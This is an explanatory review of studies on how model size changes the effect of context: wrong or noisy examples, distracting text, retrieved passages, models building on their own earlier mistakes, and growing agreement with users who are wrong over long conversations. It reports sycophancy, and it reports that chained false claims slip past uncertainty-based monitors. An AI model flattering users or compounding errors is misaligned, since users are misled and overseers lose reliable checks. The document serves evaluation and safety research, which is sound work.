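The model multiplies each example's label by a measure of the example's similarity to the new input, then averages the products. The matrix U determines which features count towards similarity, and its rank, r, is the number of independent features it can use. In the theory, model size refers to r.

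Shi and colleagues prove that the best model of rank r uses only the r features that vary most in the data (strictly, each is a combination of the original features). A larger model keeps these features with the same weights and adds less important ones. In film reviews, the important features might be words like "wonderful", and the less important ones words like "just".

Now suppose that the labels in the prompt contain random errors with variance σ². Let S be the strength of the signal in the features the model uses, and R the strength of the signal in those it leaves out. If the training prompts were long, the average squared error is about

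R + [(r + 1)S + rR + rσ²] / M.

The first term is the signal that the model misses, which shrinks as the model grows. The second is noise, and it grows with r because each extra feature lets in more error. Some of that error comes from wrong labels and some from having only a limited sample of examples. If the smaller model already uses every helpful feature, increasing the rank from r to r′ only adds error:

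(r′ − r)(S + σ²) / M.

With invented values of r = 2, r′ = 6, S = 1 and σ² = 1, the larger model's extra error falls from 0.5 with 16 examples to about 0.016 with 512, because more examples average out the noise.

The formula can also produce a crossing. Suppose that the four extra features carry a tenth of the signal, so that R = 0.1 and S = 0.9 for the smaller model. With 16 examples, the smaller model's error is about 0.41 and the larger model's is 0.81. With 512 examples, the errors are 0.11 and 0.03. The larger model overtakes the smaller one at 81 examples, because more examples average out its noise but can't recover the signal that the smaller model leaves out.

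The theory depends on strong assumptions. Real models have many layers and non-linear attention, and their size is not simply a count of features. Shi and colleagues also analyse a two-layer non-linear model and get similar results. They add that size matters only when both the training data and the prompt contain noise.

A bigger limitation is that the linear model does not explain what happens when every label is flipped. Changing the sign of every y in the prediction formula changes the sign of the answer, whatever the rank, so small and large models would flip equally. Wei and colleagues explain the behaviour of small models by saying that they stick to a prior about what labels mean, but the formula contains no such prior. The theory is better suited to prompts in which some labels are wrong at random.

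Shi and colleagues tested Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using 16 examples and 1,000 test prompts per task. Flipping the labels reduced the larger models' performance more, which matches the 2023 experiment but only partly tests the theory. In a more direct test, they added an irrelevant sentence to each input. The 13-billion-parameter model's attention went mainly to the relevant sentence, while the 70-billion-parameter model's went to both. This fits the idea that larger models use more features, but they compared only two models in this test and call their experiments preliminary.

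However, larger models tolerated one kind of noise better than smaller ones. Wei and colleagues also replaced a share of the words in their inputs with other words from the same prompt. Small models generally did no better than guessing once 25–50% of the words had been replaced, whereas large models usually fell to that level only at 75–100%.

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, use a different simplified model and reach the opposite conclusion. They prove a limit on how much error can rise when the test tasks differ from the training tasks, and the limit is lower for larger models. Because their proof is about a change in tasks, it doesn't contradict the result about noisy labels. They also tested real models on classifying text as safe or unsafe, and measured what share of the labels could be flipped before each model's accuracy fell below 70%.

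| Qwen2.5 Instruct model | Share tolerated, 4 examples | Share tolerated, 8 examples | Accuracy with 8 correct examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 37% | 44% | 84% |
| 1.5B | 40% | 51% | 97% |
| 3B | 60% | 59% | 100% |
| 7B | 57% | 47% | 98% |

Tolerance rises up to 3 billion parameters and then falls. With eight examples, the largest model tolerates barely more flipped labels than the smallest. The fixed 70% threshold also favours models that start with high accuracy, since the smallest could lose only 14 points before failing and the 3-billion-parameter model could lose 30. Across all 21 models in the study, the correlation between tolerance and accuracy with correct labels was 0.90. The tolerance figures are also rough, because they average only three random selections of examples and some exceed the 50% maximum the paper gives for the share of flipped labels.

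### Many correct examples

Adding correct examples should help, and in larger models it usually does. *MatheMagic* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful comparison across model sizes. It changed the rules of arithmetic, so that in one version "+" means multiply. The models had to work out the new rule from the examples and apply it to a new problem. As in the flipped-label experiment, the examples contradict what the model learned in training, but here following them is correct.

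Each accuracy in the table comes from five test sets of 405 problems.

| Qwen2.5 Instruct model | No examples | 8 examples | 64 examples | 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 3.9% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 1.8% |
| 1.5B | 17.4% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 16.9% |
| 3B | 19.0% | 29.4% | 31.6% | 31.0% |
| 7B | 19.0% | 29.1% | 34.7% | 38.7% |
| 14B | 19.7% | 33.0% | 45.2% | 49.3% |
| 32B | 19.7% | 42.3% | 51.2% | 57.6% |
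| 72B | 19.8% | 40.8% | 46.8% | 51.1% |

Most models start near 20% accuracy because ordinary arithmetic happens to give the right answer to about a fifth of the problems. Examples clearly help models with 3 billion or more parameters, though the 72-billion-parameter model gains less than the 32-billion-parameter one. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 19.8% to 87.2%.

The two smallest models end with slightly lower accuracy than they began with, but this is weak evidence that the examples harmed them. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's half-point drop is smaller than the variation between test sets. The scoring program could not read 64.0% of the smallest model's answers with no examples and 22.4% with 32, so that model's accuracy partly reflects how well it followed the required format.

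A reversal between model sizes is more plausible when the prompt also states the rule. Adding 512 examples then lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 43.1% to 39.7% and raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 63.5% to 72.2%. The smaller model's loss could still be chance, because many problems share a rule and the answers are therefore not all independent. If all 2,025 answers in each condition were independent, the loss would be about 2.2 standard errors and the larger model's gain about 6, both statistically significant, but the true uncertainty is larger. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the extra examples distract smaller models from the stated rule.

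Training can matter as much as size here. With 64 examples and no stated rule, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised for mathematics scored 20.4%, while the general model of the same size scored 34.7%.

In smaller models, accuracy can dip as examples are added and then recover. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (2025) tested Qwen3 models on hidden rules for transforming strings of bits. Accuracy generally rose with the logarithm of the number of examples, but in smaller models it dipped in places between 4 and 16 examples before improving again from 32 to 128. A researcher who stopped at 16 examples could mistake this dip for a lasting decline.

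Very long lists of examples can hurt larger models too. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), accuracy rose, peaked and then declined in every model as examples were added, with a sharp drop beyond 900. This included a 14-billion-parameter model that consistently did better than a 7-billion one. The accuracy of Llama 3 8B on the altered arithmetic also dropped sharply after 128 examples. Its context window could hold only 256 examples, so a nearly full window may have contributed.

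Even a few correct examples can lower a model's accuracy. In Krishna Kumar's experiment, eight correct examples of paraphrases lowered accuracy from 67.6% to 42.9% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and from 83.6% to 78.0% for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, while the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model improved slightly. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) notes that researchers have not yet tested systematically, across several datasets and modern models, whether extra examples make smaller models worse at judging how two sentences relate.

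### What to expect from correct, wrong and noisy examples

The table compares smaller and larger models within a series, since no parameter count marks the boundary.

| Examples in the prompt | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, and consistent with the prior | Usually help, with losses on some tasks | Usually help, unless accuracy is already high |
| Correct, but contrary to the prior | Help little, and may hurt in long lists | Help more, often up to hundreds of examples |
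| All wrong in a consistent way | Often do limited harm | Often do more harm, unless post-training has strengthened the prior |
| All with the same label | Can do severe harm | Can do severe harm, at least up to 8 billion parameters |
| Some wrong at random | Often do little harm | Mixed evidence |

A small proxy model is therefore likely to understate both the benefit of correct examples that teach something new and the harm of consistently wrong ones. The second error is more dangerous, because a small model may pass a test with wrong examples only because it can't learn from them. An evaluator can check for this by giving the same model examples with meaningless labels such as "Foo" and "Bar". If it can't learn those either, its resistance to wrong examples isn't evidence that a more capable model would resist them.

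For noisy examples, the evaluator should vary the share of wrong labels separately from the number of examples. The evaluator should also keep the labels balanced, because otherwise a model that copies the most common label could look like one that has learned a false rule. Examples of harmful answers need their own tests, because post-training teaches models to refuse harmful requests in addition to teaching them what words mean.

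## Irrelevant passages, retrieved passages and the model's own mistakes

Most of the text in a long context isn't there as an example to follow, but models still pick up words, facts and mistakes from it. A search tool may return ten web pages of which one is useful, and a long conversation contains every answer the model has already given, right or wrong. Whether larger models pick up less from such text depends on what it contains.

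### Words that become likelier because they appeared earlier

*Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) introduced the term contextual entrainment for a model's tendency to give a token a higher probability merely because it appeared earlier in the prompt. If a prompt opens with "Calculator" and continues "The capital of Germany is", the model gives "Calculator" a higher probability of being the next word, though usually still a very low one.

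Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured how this tendency changes with model size. Before choosing a token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The logit shift of a token t is the change in its score when context comes before the question:

Δ(t) = logit(t | context and question) − logit(t | question).

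Each extra point of difference between two tokens' logits multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.7. Kukreja and colleagues calculated the logit shift for the right answer and for a distractor, a wrong answer that appears in the context. The table illustrates the four kinds of context they used, with the question about Germany as the example. The shifts in the table are the distractor's averages in the smallest and largest of seven Cerebras-GPT models.

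| Kind of context | Example | Distractor | Shift, 111M | Shift, 13B | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | The capital of Germany is Munich. | Munich | 9.69 | 2.30 | −0.33 |
| Related | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris. | Paris | 7.06 | 3.90 | −0.13 |
| Irrelevant | The water is warm. | warm | 3.02 | 4.61 | +0.09 |
| Random | Calculator. | Calculator | 0.82 | 1.97 | +0.22 |

The exponent b comes from fitting a × N^b to the seven models, where N is the number of parameters. Doubling a model's size cuts the counterfactual shift by about 20% and raises the random shift by about 16%. All four exponents had the same signs in Pythia, a separate series of models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

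Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at continuing patterns in the text and at discarding claims that conflict with facts learned in training. A large model can reject the claim that Munich is the capital of Germany, but the single word "Calculator" contains no claim to reject. They measured only the models' outputs, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

Every kind of context moved the distractor closer to the right answer, or further ahead of it, at every size in both series. The exponents have opposite signs because the amount of movement shrank with model size for some contexts and grew for others. By the definitions used here, this is an unequal effect rather than a sign reversal.

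A larger shift doesn't necessarily produce more wrong answers either. Without any context, the smallest Cerebras model scored the right answer 6.27 points above the random word, and the largest scored it 10.42 points above. Adding the random word to the context reduced these leads to 5.54 and 8.24. The largest model's lead shrank by three times as many points but was still bigger. With a counterfactual sentence, the smallest model scored the false answer 5.53 points above the right one. Only the largest of the seven models scored the right answer higher on average, by 1.03 points.

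These are old models without post-training, and each context was a single sentence or word. The counterfactual shift had already fallen to 2.46 at 2.7 billion parameters and fell little further in larger models, which is a reason for caution about extrapolating the exponents.

Newer models show part of the same pattern. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) tested 26 models from seven families and measured the probability of a whole sentence instead of one token. If the context is "Paris is part of France" and the question is which country Tokyo is in, the model assigns a higher probability to the sentence about Paris as an answer. This effect shrank with model size in four series, including Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. All the contexts were meaningful statements, so the result supports the finding about related and counterfactual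 text but does not test whether the finding about random words holds in newer models.

Liu and Chu also found that the context had a larger effect in larger models on other answers, which don't appear in the prompt. They measured that effect as the change in an answer's log-probability, so a larger effect doesn't necessarily mean more mistakes. Related text can also improve the model's answer. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Llama 3.1 8B's top continuations of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" were words like "love" and "football". When a sentence about Russia and the Russian language preceded the phrase, the top continuation was "Spanish".

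Entrainment seems to depend on a small part of the model. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Liu and Chu greatly reduced entrainment by switching off 2–4% of the attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. This did not hurt the models' performance. The same heads mattered for many kinds of fact. That helps anyone looking for a remedy, because separate heads for each kind of fact could require separate searches, as *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) points out.

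### Irrelevant text around a question

Logit shifts show how strongly a distracting word affects a model, but users care about how many answers become wrong. In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) measured accuracy for GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. They took 200 questions from each of two reading tests, SQuAD, whose questions need one passage, and HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several documents. For each question, they kept a passage of up to 256 tokens that contained the answer and put text from other questions in front of it.

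| Test and model | 256 tokens | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1 | 57.5% | 40.5% | 33.0% | 30.5% | −27.0 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1 mini | 50.5% | 32.0% | 26.0% | 26.0% | −24.5 |
| SQuAD, GPT-4.1 | 63.5% | 59.0% | 59.5% | 57.0% | −6.5 |
| SQuAD, GPT-4.1 mini | 54.5% | 54.5% | 55.5% | 52.0% | −2.5 |

The larger model lost slightly more accuracy on both tests, although the paper's text reports the opposite for HotpotQA. With 200 questions, neither gap is good evidence that the models differ. The standard error of each gap would be about 7 points if the answers were independent. The loss depended much more on the type of question than on the model.

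Dhara and Sheth offer a simple explanation for the difference between the tests. They assume that a model spreads its attention evenly over the context, so a useful passage of s tokens in a context of L tokens gets a share s/L. The probability that the model correctly answers a question needing k separate facts is then proportional to (s/L)^k. Going from 256 to 2,048 tokens would cut accuracy to an eighth of its original level for one fact and a sixty-fourth for two. Accuracy fell by about a tenth or less on SQuAD and by about half on HotpotQA, so the formula correctly predicts a larger fall on HotpotQA but greatly overestimates both falls. Models evidently don't spread their attention evenly. The formula also doesn't include model size.

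HotpotQA may also have been harder from the start because Dhara and Sheth chose each passage for containing the answer, and some passages lacked facts needed to work it out.

Larger models seem to lose less performance than smaller ones at much greater context lengths. *Long Context, Less Focus* (2026) tested whether models could follow a user's preferences and protect private information in contexts of 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. Performance got worse as the context grew, especially in smaller models. In shorter contexts, models tended to miss one of the user's requirements, while in longer ones they more often produced badly structured or invented text. A study that stops at 2,048 tokens could miss both the decline in performance and the change in the kind of error.

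### Retrieved passages

In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents for passages that might answer a question and adds them to the prompt. The passages are meant to help, but a model may fail to use one that contains the answer, or may abandon a right answer it would have given without them.

Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, measured both failures in models with 360 million to 7 billion parameters. Each model first answered the questions without any passages, and Pandey labelled those it got right "known" and the rest "unknown". The model then answered the questions twice more, once with passages from an ordinary search and once with a passage containing the answer placed first. The table gives the share of right answers on 756 questions. Without passages, the share would by definition be 0% for unknown questions and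 100% for known ones.

| Qwen2.5 model | Unknown, ordinary search | Unknown, answer supplied | Known, ordinary search | Known, answer supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 4.6% | 10.0% | 36.0% | 43.0% |
| 3B | 6.2% | 12.8% | 46.4% | 54.4% |
| 7B | 8.0% | 14.6% | 48.8% | 58.4% |

The 7-billion-parameter model failed on more than 85% of the questions it couldn't answer without passages, even when the passages contained the answer. Adding passages also made these models fail on 42–64% of the questions they had answered correctly without them. A 360-million-parameter model answered nothing correctly with passages, but it had answered only 11 questions correctly without them.

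Whether retrieval helps overall depends on how many questions fall into each group. For the 7-billion-parameter model, 18.5% of the questions were known and 81.5% unknown. With ordinary search, the change in accuracy was therefore

0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 ≈ −3 points.

When the answer is supplied, the same calculation gives a gain of about 4 points, and the two smaller Qwen models also gain 4 to 5. Much of the overall harm therefore came from poor search results. Pandey's collection held only about 2% of English Wikipedia, and the search put a passage with the answer in its top five for just 16.3% of all questions, so most of the retrieved passages were effectively irrelevant text.

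The scoring makes the failures look somewhat worse than they were. Pandey counted an answer as right only if it matched the expected words exactly, so "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which was selected as the capital in 1908" was marked wrong. Accepting such answers would raise the largest model's score on unknown questions from 14.6% to about 21%. Some passages also mentioned the answer only in passing. Some of the known answers may have been lucky guesses that the model might have got wrong on a second attempt even without passages.

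But many failures were real. The 3-billion-parameter model described the Jutland Peninsula as a large body of water when asked which country it is in. It also replied that it could not tell from the context who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*, although a passage it was given named the composer. Telling the model it could ignore the passages barely helped. In a pilot with 200 questions, it scored 12.5% with that instruction, 12.0% when told to rely on the passages, and 19.5% with no passages.

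Both kinds of failure were less common in the larger Qwen models, so models above 8 billion parameters, which Pandey did not test, might avoid most of them. Llama 3.1 8B still fell from 24.0% without passages to 17.5% with them.

*RepoReasoner*, which tested how well models predict code output when given 10,000 or 30,000 tokens of search results, included larger models. In a third condition, the models received only the files the program used, up to 10,000 tokens.

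| Model | 10,000 tokens, search | 30,000 tokens, search | 10,000 tokens, right files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36.0% | 40.3% | 50.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 34.1% | 36.7% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 40.4% | 37.8% | 51.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 54.1% | 55.0% | 66.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.9% | 52.0% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 50.7% | 51.9% | 60.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.5% | 58.3% | 69.1% |

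Training seems to matter more than size in these results. The extra code lowered the 14-billion-parameter coding model's accuracy from 40.4% to 37.8% and raised Qwen3-235B's from 50.7% to 51.9%. But two other 14-billion-parameter models, which were trained differently, improved by more than Qwen3-235B did, and DeepSeek-R1, the largest of the open models, became slightly less accurate. With 858 questions, changes of a point or two could also be due to chance.

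Replacing the search results with the right files, without adding length, raised accuracy by 8.5 to 14.8 points in every model (last column), while tripling the length changed it by at most 4.3 points. The 14-billion-parameter models gained about as much from the right files as the larger ones did, which suggests that models of this size can use relevant text. But reading code differs from answering trivia questions, so the study can't show at what size the problem Pandey reported disappears.

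In a safety test, evaluators should record how often the retrieved text contains the information needed to answer. If a small model gives more wrong answers with retrieval, it may be failing to use good passages or responding normally to bad ones. Evaluators can tell which by rerunning the test with the right passage supplied.

### How a model's mistakes lead to more

A model's own answers stay in its context, so its mistakes become part of the text it continues. These mistakes often make further errors more likely, an effect that Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) call self-conditioning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*.

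The test task is easy at every step. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 words a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn supplies one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct totals are 88 and 57. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

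Every Qwen3 and Gemma 3 model they tested was almost perfect on the first turn, apart from the two with 4 billion parameters. Yet even Qwen3-32B, the best of them, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A little arithmetic shows how this can happen. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes t steps without error with probability p^t. The chance of a perfect run drops to 50% after

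H = ln 0.5 / ln p

steps. That is 69 steps for a model that is right 99% of the time, but only 15 for one that is right 95.5% of the time. Small gains in accuracy per step therefore bring much longer error-free runs, and larger models did last for many more turns.

The formula assumes that p stays constant, but accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. Either the growing length or the errors accumulating in the history could have caused this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format and controlled what share of them were wrong. When the history is fully correct, any fall in accuracy is due to length, as with a neutral-filler control. Any further fall when the history contains errors is due to self-conditioning.

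Model size affected the two parts differently. With a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 rose steadily with size, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect, so length alone had almost no effect on them. But their accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues report that this effect, which they call self-conditioning, doesn't shrink with size, and that it grew in their comparison at turn 100. Part of that growth may be a ceiling effect, because a model that is nearly perfect on a clean history has more accuracy to lose than one that has already deteriorated.

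A company that tests a large model on long transcripts full of correct answers could therefore conclude that long conversations are safe, and miss what happens once the model has made a few mistakes. Wrong sums are a simple example, but a model could also keep agreeing with a user because it has agreed before.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning is a side effect of in-context learning. Models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and when the history is full of errors, that continuation includes another error. If larger models are better at continuing patterns, there is no obvious reason for patterns of errors to be an exception. This resembles the flipped-label experiments, in which larger models followed wrong examples more closely, except that here the wrong examples are the model's own earlier outputs.

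The effect probably extends beyond artificial sums. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures of AI agents on three more realistic tests, looking for cases in which the agent kept repeating or building on an earlier mistake. They estimate that this happened in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). These are judgements about failed runs only, so they can't show how often an early mistake leads to failure.

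### False claims in long answers

Mistakes can also build up within a single answer. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) had models write long factual answers and checked each claim. Among Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the chance of a false claim straight after a true one fell from 74% in the smallest model to 29% in the largest. Straight after a false claim, the chance was about 80% in the smallest model (1.08 times as high) and about 50% in the largest (1.71 times as high).

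An error affected the larger model more, whether we measure the effect in percentage points, as a ratio or as an odds ratio. But the paper's title overstates the finding, because the 8-billion-parameter model was more reliable after a false claim than the 0.6-billion-parameter model was after a true one.

Chakrabarti also estimated how the share of false claims changed from the start of an answer to the end. The first two columns of figures in the table come from one of the three tests, and the other three columns are derived from those two.

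| Qwen3 model | False at start | Relative rise | False at end | Rise in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 63.0% | 14% | 72% | 9 | 1.5 |
| 1.7B | 38.3% | 49% | 57% | 19 | 2.1 |
| 4B | 26.5% | 87% | 49% | 23 | 2.7 |
| 8B | 21.2% | 97% | 42% | 20 | 2.7 |
| 14B | 18.7% | 82% | 34% | 15 | 2.2 |
| 32B | 11.1% | 153% | 28% | 17 | 3.1 |

The relative rise in false claims is more than ten times as large in the biggest model as in the smallest, which is the basis for saying that bigger models are less reliable. Measured in percentage points, however, the rise is largest at 4 billion parameters, so the trend with size depends on how the rise is measured. Each larger model also makes fewer false claims than the one before it, both at the start of the answer and at the end.

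The cause is also less certain than in the running-sum experiment, because nobody altered the history. A model may state the best-known facts about a subject first and obscure ones later, so later claims would be harder to get right even if earlier mistakes had no effect. Errors could also cluster because the model knows little about some subjects. Chakrabarti partly controlled for this by looking only at answers that mixed true and false claims, and the link between neighbouring errors remained.

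Chakrabarti provides stronger evidence from an intervention, which compared each model's token probabilities with those of a stronger model as the answer was being written. Where the two diverged sharply, the method made their disagreement more uniform across the possible next tokens while keeping its average size the same. This cut false claims in the rest of the answer by 35–74% in six models. However, the method uses information from the stronger model, so some of the improvement could come from that information and not from breaking a chain of errors.

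Later false claims in a chain were also harder to catch. Semantic entropy, a common warning sign, measures how much the meaning of a model's answer varies over repeated attempts. It was 28–34% lower for false claims that followed another false claim than for those that started a chain. A monitor that relies on the model's own uncertainty would therefore be worse at detecting the later claims, which were nearly four times as numerous as the first ones.

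### Why thinking before answering helps

Some models write out their reasoning before each answer, a behaviour that developers strengthen through reinforcement learning. When Sinha and colleagues turned on this reasoning in Qwen3 models, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every answer in the history was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing the task, which may weaken its tendency to continue whatever text came before. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn afresh. When they read the reasoning, it didn't refer back to previous answers. They did not test the two explanations separately.

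When asked to reason step by step, the ordinary Gemma 3 models wrote out their working but still made more mistakes after a history containing errors. They stopped reasoning if their earlier working was missing from the conversation, so the researchers had to leave it in, including any flawed steps.

Asking models to check their previous answers had mixed results. It helped Gemma at first, but the checks filled the context window, and accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved, partly because they made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. Deleting old turns worked better, and Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer when it could see only the most recent part of the conversation. But the running-sum task needs only the latest total, while many real conversations depend on something the user said much earlier.

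A result from a small model without thinking may therefore be weak evidence about a large model that thinks before it answers. Researchers comparing the two should at least use the same thinking setting for both and record whether old reasoning stays in the context.

### Inherited mistakes

An old mistake can do harm without causing any new ones, because the model may work correctly from the wrong result. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026), a follow-up to the running-sum study, shows this with a 400-step bookkeeping task. At each step, Qwen3-8B received a record with a code and two numbers. It had to number the record, copy the code, add the two numbers and flag any code it had already seen. Thinking was off, and the model's answers stayed in the history.

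The model numbered all 8,000 records correctly across 20 runs. Serval then added 10 to the model's record number once in each run, at about step 100. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected itself. Each of these later steps would be correct under the running-sum task's scoring rule, because the model still added one each time. When a reminder of the true number came before every later message, the model returned to the right count in all 20 runs, usually after one step.

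Irrelevant text could also start the errors. When a block of unrelated prose and made-up codes came before each record, the count went wrong at some point in all 20 runs. The block had much less effect on the sums, if any. Another block, meant to help, listed the codes already seen. It reduced mistakes in spotting repeated codes but also made the count go wrong in every run. One addition to the context can therefore make a model more reliable at one part of a task and less reliable at another, which a single overall score would not show.

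Serval repeated the unrelated block in a shorter, 200-step version and tried several remedies.

| Text before each record | Runs in which the count went wrong |
|---|---|
| Unrelated block only | 15 of 20 |
| Unrelated block and the correct count | 0 of 20 |
| Unrelated block and neutral text of the same length as the reminder | 19 of 20 |

A single reminder after the first error was much less dependable. Of the 15 runs that needed one, 5 never recovered and 4 recovered but went wrong again later. The experimenter, who knew the right count, gave the reminders. A company would need some other reliable record of the count.

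Without any added text, larger models were better at detecting repeated codes. After step 173, the rate of first errors per step was 1.3% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 0.16% for the 14-billion one and 0.05% for the 32-billion one. Counting improved less steadily with size. The 4-billion model miscounted in 14 of 20 runs, the 8- and 14-billion models in none, and the 32-billion model in 2. The largest model tended to fail either early or not at all. It made some kind of mistake within 25 steps in 5 of its 20 runs, and none in 400 steps in 6. Serval tested the altered count and the unrelated blocks only on the 8-billion model, so nobody yet knows whether the larger ones would detect errors in their own records.

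## Agreement with the user over a long conversation

A long conversation can also make a model more likely to agree with a user who is wrong. Suppose someone spends an evening planning a business with a chatbot and then claims, wrongly, that new companies pay no tax in their first year. If the chatbot confirms the claim, the cause could be the length of the conversation, the dozens of times it has already agreed with the user, or how much it has learned about the user's hopes. The company running the chatbot could have it work from a shorter history if the cause is length, or limit what it remembers if the cause is personal knowledge. If the cause is repeated agreement, a few early corrections might help.

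### Length alone

Prasad varied length and the pattern of agreement separately. The study is a single-author preprint on Zenodo, with code and data on GitHub, and covers 80,433 trials in six models. In the 67,708 trials of the main experiment, the user made a wrong claim after invented conversation had filled varying amounts of the context window. Of the 115 test items, 100 were factual errors and 15 were debatable opinions. The user backed each factual error in one of eight ways, such as citing a professor or claiming that everyone agrees.

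Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether the model had given in. An older Claude model gave the same verdict on 93.4% of 1,200 sampled trials. This agreement is reassuring, but two models from the same developer might share a bias.

Prasad concludes that small models get worse as the context window fills, while models with 24 billion or more parameters stay about the same. The table shows the rates on which Prasad bases this conclusion and the odds ratios calculated from them. Parameter counts include only the parameters active for each token.

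| Model | Empty window | Full window | Change in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3N (about 4B) | 27.7% | 38.4% | +10.7 | 1.63 |
| Qwen 7B | 13.1% | 21.2% | +8.1 | 1.78 |
| Mixtral 8x7B (about 12B) | 19.0% | 22.7% | +3.7 | 1.25 |
| Mistral 24B | 3.0% | 4.9% | +1.9 | 1.67 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (about 37B) | 7.4% | 5.5% | −1.8 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 72B | 4.6% | 8.0% | +3.4 | 1.80 |

The two smallest models worsen much more than the others in percentage points, but most of that contrast disappears in odds ratios. A full window multiplies the odds of giving in by about 1.8 in both Qwen models, although they differ tenfold in size. Mistral 24B has a higher odds ratio than Gemma or Mixtral. DeepSeek is the only model whose rate fell, and its trend was not statistically significant. The odds ratios are rough because they come from rounded rates and many trials reuse the same test items,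 but they don't support calling large models immune. Prasad's results table describes the trend in Qwen 72B as a gradual ramp, although the summary counts it among the flat models.

A company choosing between the Qwen models should still prefer the large one, because filling the context window adds about 34 bad answers per thousand with the large model and 81 with the small one.

The two models also get worse at different points in the conversation. After its jump in the first few hundred tokens, Qwen 7B's rate levels off, and its average over all lengths, 21.3%, is almost the same as its rate with a full window. Qwen 72B seems to keep getting worse as the conversation goes on. Its average is 6.7%, about midway between its rates with an empty and a full window, which fits a steady rise.

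These full-window rates pool conversations in which the model agreed with the user, corrected the user, or did neither, so they don't isolate the effect of length. *From Preference Data to Personalization* provides a cleaner test because the added text was always the same 89 messages about maths, science and coding. It reports an average fall of 1.45 points after 32,000 tokens of this analytical conversation (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 1.8).

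Jain and colleagues found the opposite in some models. They had 38 students each use one continuous chat with GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks. The chats averaged 34,416 tokens. They then placed these chats before ten requests for advice, adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. For comparison, they built synthetic chats of the same length from conversations unrelated to the student.

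The synthetic chats raised sycophancy by 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 points in Llama 4 Scout, while the students' real chats raised it by 12 and 25 points. For Gemini, chats with no information about the user therefore produced an increase about three-quarters as large as the real chats did. One of the researchers infers in MIT LIDS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* that a conversation's length may sometimes matter more than its content. The 15-point figure for Llama is less reliable because the model often produced nonsense after the synthetic chats, and the researchers had to exclude 55% of them.

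The two studies may disagree because neither used truly neutral text. In the synthetic chats, ChatGPT answered questions and helped with writing, so they showed an assistant doing whatever the user asked. Pages of maths and code might instead encourage a model to check claims. The tasks also differed, and it is harder to judge whether someone behaved badly than whether a statement is false. The safest conclusion is that length alone can increase agreement in some models but not in general.

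### A history of agreeing or correcting

Prasad's three kinds of filler show how much the pattern of earlier answers affects sycophancy. In neutral filler, the user and the model chat about topics such as cooking and travel. In agreement filler, the model agrees with the user, and in correction filler, it corrects the user. The table gives the sycophancy rate after each kind of filler and two odds ratios calculated from these rates.

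| Model | After agreement | After neutral chat | After correction | Odds ratio, agreement against neutral | Odds ratio, neutral against correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3N | 41.2% | 36.2% | 25.1% | 1.23 | 1.69 |
| Qwen 7B | 25.3% | 23.1% | 15.6% | 1.13 | 1.63 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 27.9% | 26.6% | 13.6% | 1.07 | 2.30 |
| Mistral 24B | 5.6% | 3.8% | 2.1% | 1.50 | 1.84 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8.6% | 5.7% | 3.7% | 1.56 | 1.57 |
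| Qwen 72B | 10.2% | 5.8% | 4.2% | 1.84 | 1.40 |

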